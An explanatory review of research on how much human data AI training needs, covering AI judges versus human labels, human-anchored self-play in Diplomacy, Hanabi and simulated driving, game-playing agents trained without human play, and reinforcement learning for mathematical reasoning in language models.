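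AI judges agree with people much more often when one response is obviously better. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), an AI judge agreed with people on 97.5% of pairs, but people had given the better responses an average score of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse ones 0.12. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used three AI judges to compare corrections of grammatical errors. Their majority label matched the human consensus 77% of the time when all three agreed and 58% of the time when they split two to one. The samples were small (50 pairs each), but they suggest that disagreement between AI judges is a useful sign that a person should check the pair.

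A small number of human labels can be enough when they correct AI labels. *RLTHF* (2025) started with AI labels and had people correct selected ones. With only 6–7% as many human labels as full human labelling, it trained better language models. It also beat AI labels alone and the same number of human labels on randomly chosen examples, so the choice of examples mattered. It probably beat full human labelling because it also filtered out unreliable examples.

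AI labels alone may be good enough for some tasks. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained hate-speech classifiers on 3,800 labels. Labels from one AI model worked as well as human labels or slightly better, while labels from another worked slightly worse. These labels were for single posts, not comparisons.

Developers still need people to check whether an AI judge can be trusted. On a set of chatbot comparisons, *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) needed about 870 human labels to estimate, within a range 10 percentage points wide, how often an AI judge agreed with people, and about 1,970 for a range of 7 points. Checking a judge this precisely can therefore take about as many human comparisons as Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to start learning. Because agreement varies so much between tasks, a developer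 who checks a judge on summaries would have to check it again before using it to judge harmlessness.

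## Human behaviour as a constraint on self-play

Designers can use recordings of human behaviour to keep an agent close to human habits while it practises against copies of itself. A 2026 driving study measured how long these recordings have to be.

### How self-play settles on a convention

In the narrow-road example, two cars earn 1 if they follow the same convention and 0 otherwise. If an agent keeps left with probability p and plays against a copy of itself, keeping left earns p on average and keeping right earns 1 − p. At p = 0.5 the two are equal, but random exploration soon pushes p to, say, 0.51. Keeping left then earns slightly more, so training raises p further until the agent always keeps left. If exploration had moved p to 0.49 instead, the agent would have ended up always keeping right. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither car can do better by changing sides alone.

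In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained agents in a traffic game. Ten agents moved around a small grid, receiving a reward of 1 for each destination they reached and −5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, two conventions emerged, driving on the left and driving on the right. Agents earned high rewards with their training partners but much lower rewards when placed in a group that used the other convention.

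The researchers then recorded 20 actions from an established group, two from each agent, and trained a newcomer by self-play with an added loss term for cloning those actions. This was enough to steer the newcomer to the group's side of the road. Cloning the 20 actions without self-play produced a poor driver. The recorded drivers were trained agents rather than people, but the same reasoning applies to people. The recording only has to move p to the correct side of 0.5 for self-play to converge on the group's convention.

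Some conventions take more data to identify. In another of their games, a speaker used a set of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to visit. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so identifying the right code takes about 13 yes-or-no answers, compared with one for a choice between two conventions. In a third game, two agents could each gather plants worth 1 or meet at a stag worth 5 to each. Early in training a partner rarely turns up at the stag, so the agents learn to gather plants, and self-play never found joint hunting. With a moderate number of recorded actions from hunters, it often did, so the recordings helped the agents learn a better strategy as well as match their partners.

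Conventions matter much less in two-player zero-sum games such as chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose such a game has two equilibria. In one, White plays strategy A and Black plays B. In the other, White plays A′ and Black plays B′. Let u be White's average result. If an agent that learned A meets a stranger who plays B′, then:

- B is Black's best reply to A, so a switch to B′ cannot hurt White: u(A, B) ≤ u(A, B′).
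- A′ is White's best reply to B′, so A cannot do better than A′ there: u(A, B′) ≤ u(A′, B′).
- The same two arguments with the equilibria swapped give u(A′, B′) ≤ u(A′, B) ≤ u(A, B).

The chain starts and ends with u(A, B), so all four results are equal and the agent loses nothing by playing a stranger. The first step fails in the narrow-road example, where the other driver wants the same outcome as the agent, so both lose if that driver switches sides.

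### Pulling the agent towards a cloned policy

Lerer and Peysakhovich put the recorded actions directly in the loss. A common alternative is to penalise departures from an anchor policy τ cloned from human data. In *piKL*, a search method from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, the agent chooses its policy π to maximise

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ KL(π‖τ)

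The first term is the average value of the agent's actions. The second is λ times the KL divergence, which is Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)]. To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(a) = λ log π*(a) − λ log τ(a) + λ log Z. Put this into the objective, and the terms in τ cancel, leaving

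λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π*)

The agent's policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best choice is π = π*. In short,

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose the first of two actions 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, but the second is better, with a value of 1 against 0. At λ = 1, the first action gets a weight of 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and the second gets 0.1 × e¹ = 0.27, so the second action's probability is 0.27 ÷ 1.17, or 0.23. It rises to 0.45 at λ = 0.5 and to nearly 1 at λ = 0.1. The shift away from human behaviour depends on the gap in value divided by λ, so a λ that keeps an agent close to human behaviour in one game may not do so in another with larger rewards.

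If the two actions have the same value, the exponential factors cancel and the agent copies the human probabilities exactly, however small λ is. The method therefore suits conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. Left and right are equally good at the start of self-play, so the anchor breaks the tie, and the reward then reinforces the side humans use.

The driving study, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measures the divergence in the other direction, as KL(τ‖π). For fixed values, the best policy is then

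π(a) = λτ(a) ÷ (μ − Q(a))

where μ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the look-ahead search in many game-playing programs approximately solves a problem of this kind. In the same example, the two directions give the better action these probabilities:

| λ | Penalty on KL(π‖τ) | Penalty on KL(τ‖π) |
|---|---|---|
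| 1 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The driving study's penalty, KL(τ‖π), is large when the agent never does things people do, while KL(π‖τ) is large when the agent does things people never do. With a weak penalty, KL(τ‖π) still leaves the usual human action a probability of 9%, while KL(π‖τ) nearly eliminates it. If the anchor always brakes and the agent swerves one time in ten, KL(π‖τ) is infinite, but KL(τ‖π) is only −log 0.9, or about 0.1. The study's penalty is therefore better at preserving human actions than at preventing inhuman ones. Jacob and colleagues noticed the same difference between two of their methods and did not find the exact form critical.

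Apart from a constant, KL(τ‖π) equals −Σ τ(a) log π(a), the behaviour-cloning loss with the anchor's actions as labels. Training applies this loss in the states the agent reaches, as DAgger does, but a network supplies the labels, so labelling takes none of a person's time. The labels are only as good as the anchor, which may not have been trained on any state like the current one.

### Diplomacy and Hanabi

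The board game Diplomacy provided an early large-scale example of the problem. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, writing their orders in secret and revealing them all at once. One player's unit can support another's attack, but the support works only if it exactly matches the move. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so allies must independently choose the same plan. Each player receives a share of the score, and seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

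Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without human data. In a two-player version of the game, it averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. Its play was superhuman but not a perfect equilibrium, since a program trained to exploit it won about 90% of the time.

With seven players, DORA did well only among copies of itself. A single DORA averaged 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, while a single SearchBot averaged 1.1% against six DORAs. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA a second time from a different random start. When each of the two resulting agents played six copies of the other, they averaged 7.5% and 3.2%. DORA therefore did poorly against unfamiliar agents in general, including those trained by the same method.

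Starting from human play and then switching to self-play is not enough to prevent this. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested an agent that began with networks trained on human games. Its play drifted away from people's as self-play went on, and it averaged 15% in a mixed population of programs, little better than DORA's 13%. An agent kept close to human play throughout training averaged 28%.

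Keeping an agent close to human play need not weaken it. When Jacob and colleagues set λ to 0.1 in Diplomacy, their search predicted human moves about as well as the cloned policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, the search was both stronger and better at predicting human moves than search without the human constraint.

Diplodocus, the anchored agent in the 2022 work, runs this kind of search throughout self-play. It models other players as having different values of λ, so some stick closely to human habits and others mostly pursue reward. Its own λ is only 0.0001 after the first turn, so it uses the anchor mainly to predict the other players and is fairly free to choose the best response.

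The researchers entered four agents in a tournament with 62 people. Every game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. The ranking covers the 43 participants, people and agents, who played at least five games.

| Agent | Use of human data | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor throughout self-play, with larger λ in training | 27% | 1 |
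| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor throughout self-play, with smaller λ for some players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained to beat a cloned human policy | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

Each agent played 50 games, with standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues accept that the results are too uncertain to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is much more certain, because it is almost three times its standard error. Three expert players also judged the agents' games without knowing which agent was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

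In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players can see each other's cards but not their own, and they share a limited supply of hints. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, built an anchored agent and paired it with 56 people of mixed ability. The pairs averaged 17.2 points out of 25. The same people averaged 14.5 with human experts they had not played with before, and 16.7 with an unanchored agent trained to play with a cloned human policy. The difference between the two agents was well within the margin of error. In a second experiment with expert partners, the anchored agent scored 22.2 and the other 21.2, a suggestive difference that could still be due to chance (p = 0.097).

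Both Hanabi agents learned from human games, so the cloned partner may already have contained most of what people contributed. The anchor also came from about 240,000 human games, and Hu and colleagues name this need for data as the method's main limitation. None of these experiments varied the amount of human data to find out how much was necessary.

### From ten minutes to thirty hours of driving

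Driving mixes private goals with shared conventions, and more self-play does not seem to teach an agent to cope with unfamiliar drivers. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers by self-play for 100 billion steps. The drivers rarely caused collisions when driving among copies of themselves, but they caused about ten times as many among cars controlled by a simple rule-based program, and that rate did not fall steadily as training continued.

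Cornelisse and colleagues tested whether a small amount of human driving would help. Their scenes came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of nine-second recordings of real traffic. Each agent earned 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, with no hand-tuned rewards for driving politely. Training had two stages:

1. The researchers cloned an anchor from the movements of the recording car, which had an expert human driver. They made four anchors, from 67, 200, 1,200 and 12,000 scenes, or about 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving.
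2. A new policy then learned by self-play for 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, with a penalty of 0.075 × KL(τ‖π) in its loss.

An earlier system, *SPACeR* (2025), also anchored self-play to a model of human driving, but in most of its experiments the pedestrians and cyclists followed recordings of humans. Its agents could therefore learn from human behaviour through both the anchor and the recordings. In the 2026 study, the learning policy controlled everyone in the scene, so human behaviour influenced training only through the anchor.

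Thirty minutes of human driving is 18,000 steps, less than one for every million steps of self-play. As with a reward model, this small amount of human data affected every update, because training could consult the anchor in any state. Self-play supplied most of the skill. On its own, the 30-minute anchor reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes, while the policy trained with it did so in 96.8%.

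For the main test, the trained policy drove one car through 10,000 new scenes while everyone else followed their recorded paths. A collision counts as at-fault when the other vehicle is in front of the policy's car and the policy's car is moving towards it.

| Human driving in the anchor | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
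| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

At-fault collisions fell by a third with ten minutes of human driving and by two thirds with thirty. After that they stayed about the same, as the last three rows differ by less than the reported margins of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. SMART, a model trained by imitation alone, caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes when given the same 30 minutes. With the full 52 days of recordings, its rate was 1.6%, still more than twice that of the self-play policy with a 30-minute anchor.

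The ten-minute anchor reduced the collisions the agent caused but raised total collisions from 2.7% to 3.9%, so collisions that were not the agent's fault must have risen from 0.6% to 2.5%. The agent may have slowed or hesitated where the recorded driver kept moving, so that cars following fixed paths ran into it. The ten-minute anchor was also the least accurate, matching the exact human action in only 23% of new cases, compared with 48% for the three-hour anchor. All the anchors had the same λ, and a weaker pull towards such an inaccurate model might have done less harm.

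Every anchor also roughly doubled the rate of leaving the road. At 30 minutes this cancelled out the benefit of fewer collisions, leaving the rate of clean success almost identical to that of the policy without an anchor. Imitating people may be part of the cause. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human drivers' movements in the simulator, the cars left the road in 0.8% of scenes, or 1.2% after rounding the movements to the actions available to the agent. A policy that drives more like these people will probably cross the simulator's road edges about as often as they do.

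The researchers report the best policy for each amount of data and list a single random seed, so the margins probably leave out how much the results would change if they retrained each policy. The fall from 2.1% to 0.7% is large enough to be convincing, but the amount of data at which the curve levels off is much less certain.

### Gentler collisions and a slower pace

The anchor also changed how the agents drove when nothing went wrong. They reached their destinations in 3.8 seconds on average without it and 6.4 seconds with it, in scenes where the recorded drivers had up to nine seconds. Self-play favoured speed, even though no one had specified it as a goal, because rewards were discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. A reward of 1 is therefore worth 0.68 after 38 steps but only 0.53 after 64. The anchor corrected perhaps half of the resulting difference from human driving.

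The agents' positions confirm that pace changed more than route. Without an anchor, they were on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the human driver along the road, but only 2.4 metres to one side. The anchor cut these errors to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. In the researchers' videos, the anchored agents also kept larger gaps, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions.

Slower driving should make collisions less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues measured severity by the sudden change in the agent's speed at impact. The largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second, and the average from 2.10 to 1.78. They also report that the share of collisions above 15 mph, where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. However, the figures for the unanchored agent are inconsistent. If 23.3% of its collisions were above 15 mph and 61.6% were above 5 mph, the average would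 have to be at least 2.4 metres per second, not the reported 2.10. The fall in the worst impacts is probably real, but its exact size is doubtful.

On a Waymo test that compares simulated with recorded traffic, the realism score rose from 0.680 without an anchor to 0.725 with an anchor built from 30 minutes of human data. Longer recordings did not raise it further, and the researchers suspect that the anchor's quality limited the score. SMART, trained on all 52 days, was the most realistic, at 0.755. It still caused more collisions, because a model can closely resemble human drivers on average and yet make mistakes they would not.

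### How well the driving result holds up

No person reacted to the agent in any of these tests. A replayed driver will not brake for a car that pulls out or wave through one that is waiting. The tests therefore measure whether the agent can fit around what people did on one occasion, which is only part of coordinating with them. They also favour agents that have adapted to traffic that never responds. Agents trained directly against replayed drivers had at-fault collision rates of 0.2–0.3% in the replay test, lower than with any anchor, but 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves.

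Most recorded scenes are also easy. Distelzweig and colleagues found that staying in lane and checking for collisions was enough for a near-perfect score on a widely used driving benchmark. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore picked the 200 scenes in which the recording car's path crossed other paths most often, and ran each policy ten times in each. They also replaced the replayed drivers with rule-based ones that follow their lanes and brake to keep a safe gap. The table shows at-fault collisions in these hard scenes.

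| Human driving in the anchor | With replayed people | With the reactive program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

The anchors still helped among replayed people, but even the best policy caused a collision in about 2% of attempts. SMART with 52 days of data did so in 2.7%, so the self-play policies no longer had a large lead on that measure, though they still reached their destinations cleanly far more often. Some of these collisions were nearly unavoidable because a replayed car suddenly cut into the agent's lane.

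With reactive traffic, the benefit was smaller and less regular. The three-hour anchor was hardly better than no anchor, and the margins of about 0.4 percentage points make most of the rows hard to tell apart. When the researchers trained on 10,000 scenes instead of 50,000, the 30-minute anchor did slightly worse than no anchor in this test, at 3.5% against 3.2%. These results suggest that part of the benefit in the main test came from fitting recorded behaviour in particular. They do not show that the anchor would fail on real roads, because the rule-based program is a poor stand-in for a person. An experiment with people driving simulated cars alongside the agents would be much more informative.

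Training also used more human data than the 30 minutes in the anchor. Every run, including the one without an anchor, took its road maps, starting positions and destinations from human driving logs. The largest runs used 50,000 scenes, or 125 hours of recorded traffic. These details are easier to collect than good demonstrations, but they affected the results more than the anchor. Without an anchor, increasing the number of training scenes from 10 to 50,000 cut at-fault collisions in the hard scenes with replayed people from 46.2% to 4.9%. Adding the 30-minute anchor to the 50,000 scenes cut them to 2.6%.

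The logs also contain some of the convention that agents are meant to learn from the anchor. A car recorded on a road where people keep right usually starts in a right-hand lane, facing the correct way, with a destination a few seconds further along. An agent in that position has little reason to cross to the left, whatever its reward omits. Agents trained without an anchor therefore could not settle on the wrong side of the road as freely as Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents could, and mostly subtler habits were left to learn from the anchor, such as how fast to drive and when to give way. Measuring how much human driving it takes to learn the side of the road itself would require starting the cars at random positions and choosing their destinations independently of where people went.

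## Why some training needs a minimum of human input and some needs none

A small amount of human input can fail to help for at least four reasons. Self-play can overwrite what the agent learned from people before they return to give more input. The agent may never succeed at the task, so it has no successes to learn from. A reward model trained on too few judgements may not distinguish good behaviour from bad. An anchor policy built from too few recordings may be too inaccurate to help. These causes need different remedies, and not all of them produce a sharp threshold.

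### How fast self-play erases a lesson

Kalles blamed overwriting for the weakness of his agents with few human games. A simple model shows what this explanation predicts. It is only an illustration, with invented rates. Let h be the influence of the human lesson on the agent's play, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Each human game closes a share a of the remaining gap, and each self-play game erases a share b of the current influence:

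human game: h ← h + a(1 − h)

self-play game: h ← h − bh

Suppose that sessions of n human games alternate with m games of self-play. A session multiplies the gap by q = (1 − a)ⁿ, and the self-play that follows multiplies the influence by s = (1 − b)ᵐ. If the influence is h after one session, it is sh before the next. That session starts with a gap of 1 − sh and leaves a gap of q(1 − sh). Once the cycle has settled, this must equal 1 − h, so

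h = (1 − q) ÷ (1 − qs)

The table uses a = 0.1, b = 0.002 and 1,000 games of self-play between sessions.

| Human games per session | Influence after the session | Influence before the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 21% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 38% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 68% | 9% |
| 20 | 89% | 12% |

The influence of human games declines gradually as their number falls, with no sudden drop to zero. Going from two games to one roughly halves it. Overwriting can therefore explain why agents with few human games are weaker, but it can't by itself explain a minimum below which they learn nothing.

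The spacing of human games matters as well as their density. One human game after every 100 games of self-play gives the same density as ten after every 1,000, but the shorter gaps keep human influence between 31% and 38% instead of varying between 9% and 68%. Longer human sessions cannot make up for long gaps, because at most 13.5% of any lesson remains after 1,000 games of self-play.

A threshold needs a further cause, such as a tipping point beyond which self-play strengthens what the agent learned from people. In the narrow-road example, self-play reinforces whichever convention is already more common. Suppose the tipping point is at a human influence of h = 0.5 and the agent starts from zero. Six human games raise the influence to 47%, and self-play then erases it. Seven raise it to 52%, and self-play then keeps increasing it without more human games. A tipping point might also explain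 why RLGame agents did almost as well with 10,000 games of self-play between sessions as with 1,000, since in the simple model 10,000 games erase practically all the human influence.

If the designer stores the human data, training can reuse it at every update without more human input. Training must still use the data often enough to keep later updates from overwriting what the agent learned from it, but this doesn't set a minimum on the time people spend providing the data.

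### Where to expect a sharp threshold

A sharp threshold is most likely when the agent has to succeed before it can learn. Suppose a task takes 20 moves, with four possible actions at each, and the agent gets a million attempts. It copies the opening moves perfectly from a partial demonstration and has to find the rest by chance. If the demonstration covers eight moves, the agent has a 6% chance of succeeding at least once. If it covers ten, the chance is 61%, and if it covers twelve, success is practically certain.

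What the demonstrations cover matters much more than how many there are. Their density in the training data matters little as long as it is above zero. R2D3 earned no reward without demonstrations, but on most tasks it did best when they made up only 1/256 of its training data.

For a reward model, the number of different comparisons matters most, and their density hardly matters because the model grades every step. Gao and colleagues' threshold of about 2,000 comparisons suggests that adding comparisons helps little at first, then brings diminishing returns once the threshold is passed. Careless labels raise the number of comparisons needed.

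An anchor's usefulness depends on its accuracy, and more recordings help only by improving it. Accuracy tends to improve gradually, so the benefit should too. But an inaccurate anchor can do harm. Driving agents with an anchor trained on ten minutes of recordings had more collisions in total than agents without one. How much data an anchor needs before it helps also depends on how strongly it pulls on the agent, which the designer can change.

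| Cause of the minimum | What matters most | Expected shape | Remedy that takes little human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play overwrites human lessons | Density and spacing | Gradual decline | Store the human data and keep training on it |
| The agent never succeeds | Coverage of the hard parts | Sharp threshold | Easier starting positions or partial credit |
| The reward model is guessing | Number of different comparisons | Slow start, then diminishing returns | Collect comparisons from the current policy |
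| The anchor is inaccurate | Quality of the anchor | Gradual, with possible harm at first | Weaken the pull |

### Board games without human play

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games partly because even random play gave it something to learn from. Go players count their territory at the end, so a finished game has a winner even if both players placed their stones at random. The rules are also easy to program exactly, which makes it practical to run millions of practice games.

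Search also provided training examples, which Plaat describes as using planning to generate examples for the network. Before each move, the program looks ahead, and the move it then selects is usually better than the network's first choice. The network trains to choose that better move without searching. As the network improves, so does the search, which keeps the examples slightly better than the network's own play. In 2018, AlphaZero used the same approach to master chess and shogi as well as Go. All three are two-player zero-sum games, so an agent can play them well without learning its opponent's conventions.

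Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces, was much harder. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, and a good move depends on what the opponent is likely to believe. Self-play in such games tends to cycle through the same strategies, because each one has a counter-strategy. An industrial research effort costing millions of dollars had failed to beat the best human players.

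*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned Stratego entirely by self-play. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and the program did not adapt to him. Training cost only a few thousand dollars.

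Sokota and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to a better learning rule. Early in training, the program makes large updates under strong regularisation, which restrains the policy and weakens the cycles. Later, it reduces the update size and the regularisation together. The program also had a simulator that could run millions of steps per second. A lack of human games had evidently not held back Stratego programs.

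The same techniques set records in Hanabi, but Sokota and colleagues report no Hanabi games with people, so the result does not show that the program would be a good partner for a person. DORA's poor results among unfamiliar Diplomacy players are a reason for doubt.

### StarCraft with and without human data

StarCraft II seems to need human data far more. Players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy all the opponent's buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with around 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

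DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games and then improved by reinforcement learning. It finished above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues also measured how much each use of the human data contributed, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. These tests used one map, one match-up and at most 10 billion training steps. On the rating scale used, a program that never acts scored 0 and the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent scored 418.

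| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation first, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a constant pull towards the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with guidance from human build orders and army choices | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent would win fewer than one game in five against the Very Easy opponent, according to the usual Elo formula. Vinyals and colleagues give an example of why exploration fails. An agent that fights well with ground units does worse when it first tries aircraft, because it does not yet know how to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the long sequence of actions needed to build aircraft and use them well, so the agent returns to ground units.

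The table also provides some of the best evidence for overwriting. Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points. The constant pull added another 380 without any new recordings, enough to win about nine games in ten against the agent without it. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning wears away useful human habits unless something renews them, but the pull may also have made training more stable in other ways.

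Agents can also forget what they discovered themselves. Vinyals and colleagues measured each agent's win rate against the past version it did worst against. Agents trained only against current copies averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for agents that also practised against older versions. Training against older versions can therefore prevent some forgetting without any human data.

This experiment does not prove that StarCraft is impossible to learn without human games, because the agent with no human data had a limited training run and nobody had simplified the game for it. Results from a smaller strategy game show how much that can matter.

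### An easier start instead of a demonstration

In Generals.io, two players expand across a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares and try to capture each other's general. They see only the squares near their own territory. The agent has fewer than 5,000 choices per turn, so the game is much simpler than StarCraft, but a player that moves at random on a full-sized map still rarely captures the enemy general.

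Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, found that training directly on full-sized maps was ineffective, so they started the generals two to six steps apart, where even a clumsy player sometimes wins. They increased the distance each time the agent won at least 60% of 512 test games against a random player. After five stages, the generals were 17 to 28 steps apart, as in the real game.

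This resembles starting an agent near the end of a demonstration, but it needs no recording. The researchers only had to know what makes the game easier. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. The best earlier learning program had copied expert games and used hand-designed rewards for progress.

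Straka and colleagues also tested such hand-designed rewards on their own agent. The rewards gave it a lead of 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training, but only 90 after 48. With a suitable curriculum, they seem to have helped mainly early in training. OpenAI Five, which reached superhuman level in the video game Dota 2 without demonstrations, also used detailed hand-designed rewards and trained against a pool of its own past versions.

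It is unclear whether a similar curriculum would be enough for StarCraft. Moving the bases closer together would make attacks easier, but the agent would still have to discover how to build an economy and use each type of unit.

### Driving without human drivers

Driving agents can also learn without recordings of human drivers. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simulator called GIGAFLOW, which places up to 150 road users on a map with random starting points and destinations. A single network controls all of them, from pedestrians to lorries. The simulated road users covered 1.6 billion km in less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

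The trained policy beat specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. In one, the other cars followed the routes of recorded human drivers, but a program controlled their speed. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and its fault. Among copies of itself with cautious settings, it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents. All of these results come from simulation, and driving among cautious copies is much easier than driving in a real city.

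The reward has nine terms, which cover reaching destinations, colliding, leaving the road, accelerating uncomfortably, following lanes, keeping up speed, reversing, running red lights and taking time. The agent therefore receives useful feedback long before it can complete a journey. The lane term includes a reward for driving in the designated direction, so the agent can learn which side of the road to use from the map and the reward together. People supplied this convention in writing rather than by demonstration.

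Each agent had different weights for these terms. Most agents learned to drive sensibly, but some were likely to run red lights and a few drove against the traffic. Up to 5% of agents sometimes could not see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked without warning. A policy trained among such drivers is less likely to depend on other drivers behaving as it does.

Cornelisse and colleagues took almost the opposite approach. They defined a reward for only three outcomes and relied on 30 minutes of human driving for the rest. A short recording can replace some reward design because it contains habits that nobody has to identify or describe. However, *TerraZero* (2026), a driving project that uses no demonstrations, argues that imitation ties agents to the recorded behaviour and discourages them from exploring beyond it.

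GIGAFLOW's results may be difficult to reproduce. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) worked towards them with a different simulator and several major changes to the training, but its models did not perform as well. Large-scale self-play is therefore probably not enough without careful engineering.

### When every attempt fails

Language models can learn mathematics by reinforcement learning when a program can check their final answers. In a common method called group-relative training, the model attempts each question several times and compares the results. If attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, its advantage is

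Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and only one is correct. The average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The correct attempt has an advantage of 3.87, which makes its steps much more likely in future, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.26. But if all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the question, even if some of the failed attempts came close.

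| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 16 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% |

On hard questions, when the success rate falls tenfold, useful groups become about ten times rarer. This decline is gradual, but a training run includes a limited number of attempts. If the expected wait for a success is much longer than the run, the result looks like a threshold.

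*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained in this way without first showing it worked solutions. Its accuracy on problems from AIME, an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training went through the set of questions only 1.6 times, with 16 attempts at each question per pass. If the model had a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt, even 32 attempts would give it only about a one in four chance of producing a correct answer.

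R1-Zero could learn without worked solutions because it started from a model that had already learned from a vast amount of text and could solve some competition problems. If that model had a 15.6% chance of solving every question, 93% of groups of answers would contain a correct one. The real share was probably lower because some questions are much harder than others, but there was clearly plenty to learn from.

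R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the next version, R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning and added a reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly reduced performance but made the answers easier to read. R1-Zero had become competent without such examples, but they helped make R1's reasoning suitable for people.

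### Learning from one question

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the data much further in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained a small mathematical language model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single question about wind pressure on a sail. Its accuracy on a 500-problem test rose from 36.0% to 74.0%, close to the 75.2% it reached when trained on 1,209 questions.

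The model could already nearly solve the question. Before training, 6.3% of its answers matched the answer key's 12.8, and another 57.8% gave 12.7, which is slightly more accurate. Each training step included 1,024 attempts at the question, so about 64 should have earned a reward even at the start. One question therefore produced a lot of varied experience, nearly all of it from the model.

Training on a single question helped less when the model almost never answered it correctly. A question with a wrong answer in the key raised accuracy by 18 points and one that was too difficult raised it by nine, while the other single questions tested raised it by 28 to 38. This is consistent with the need for some successes, but it does not explain why the model improved at all when it earned almost no reward.

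Training also encouraged varied answers, which is part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues found that this alone, with no reward for being correct, raised accuracy by 27.4 points. Some of the improvement came from learning to present answers in the expected format, which the original model often failed to do. But rewarding correct answers without encouraging variety also raised accuracy, by about 36 points, so the two effects overlap.

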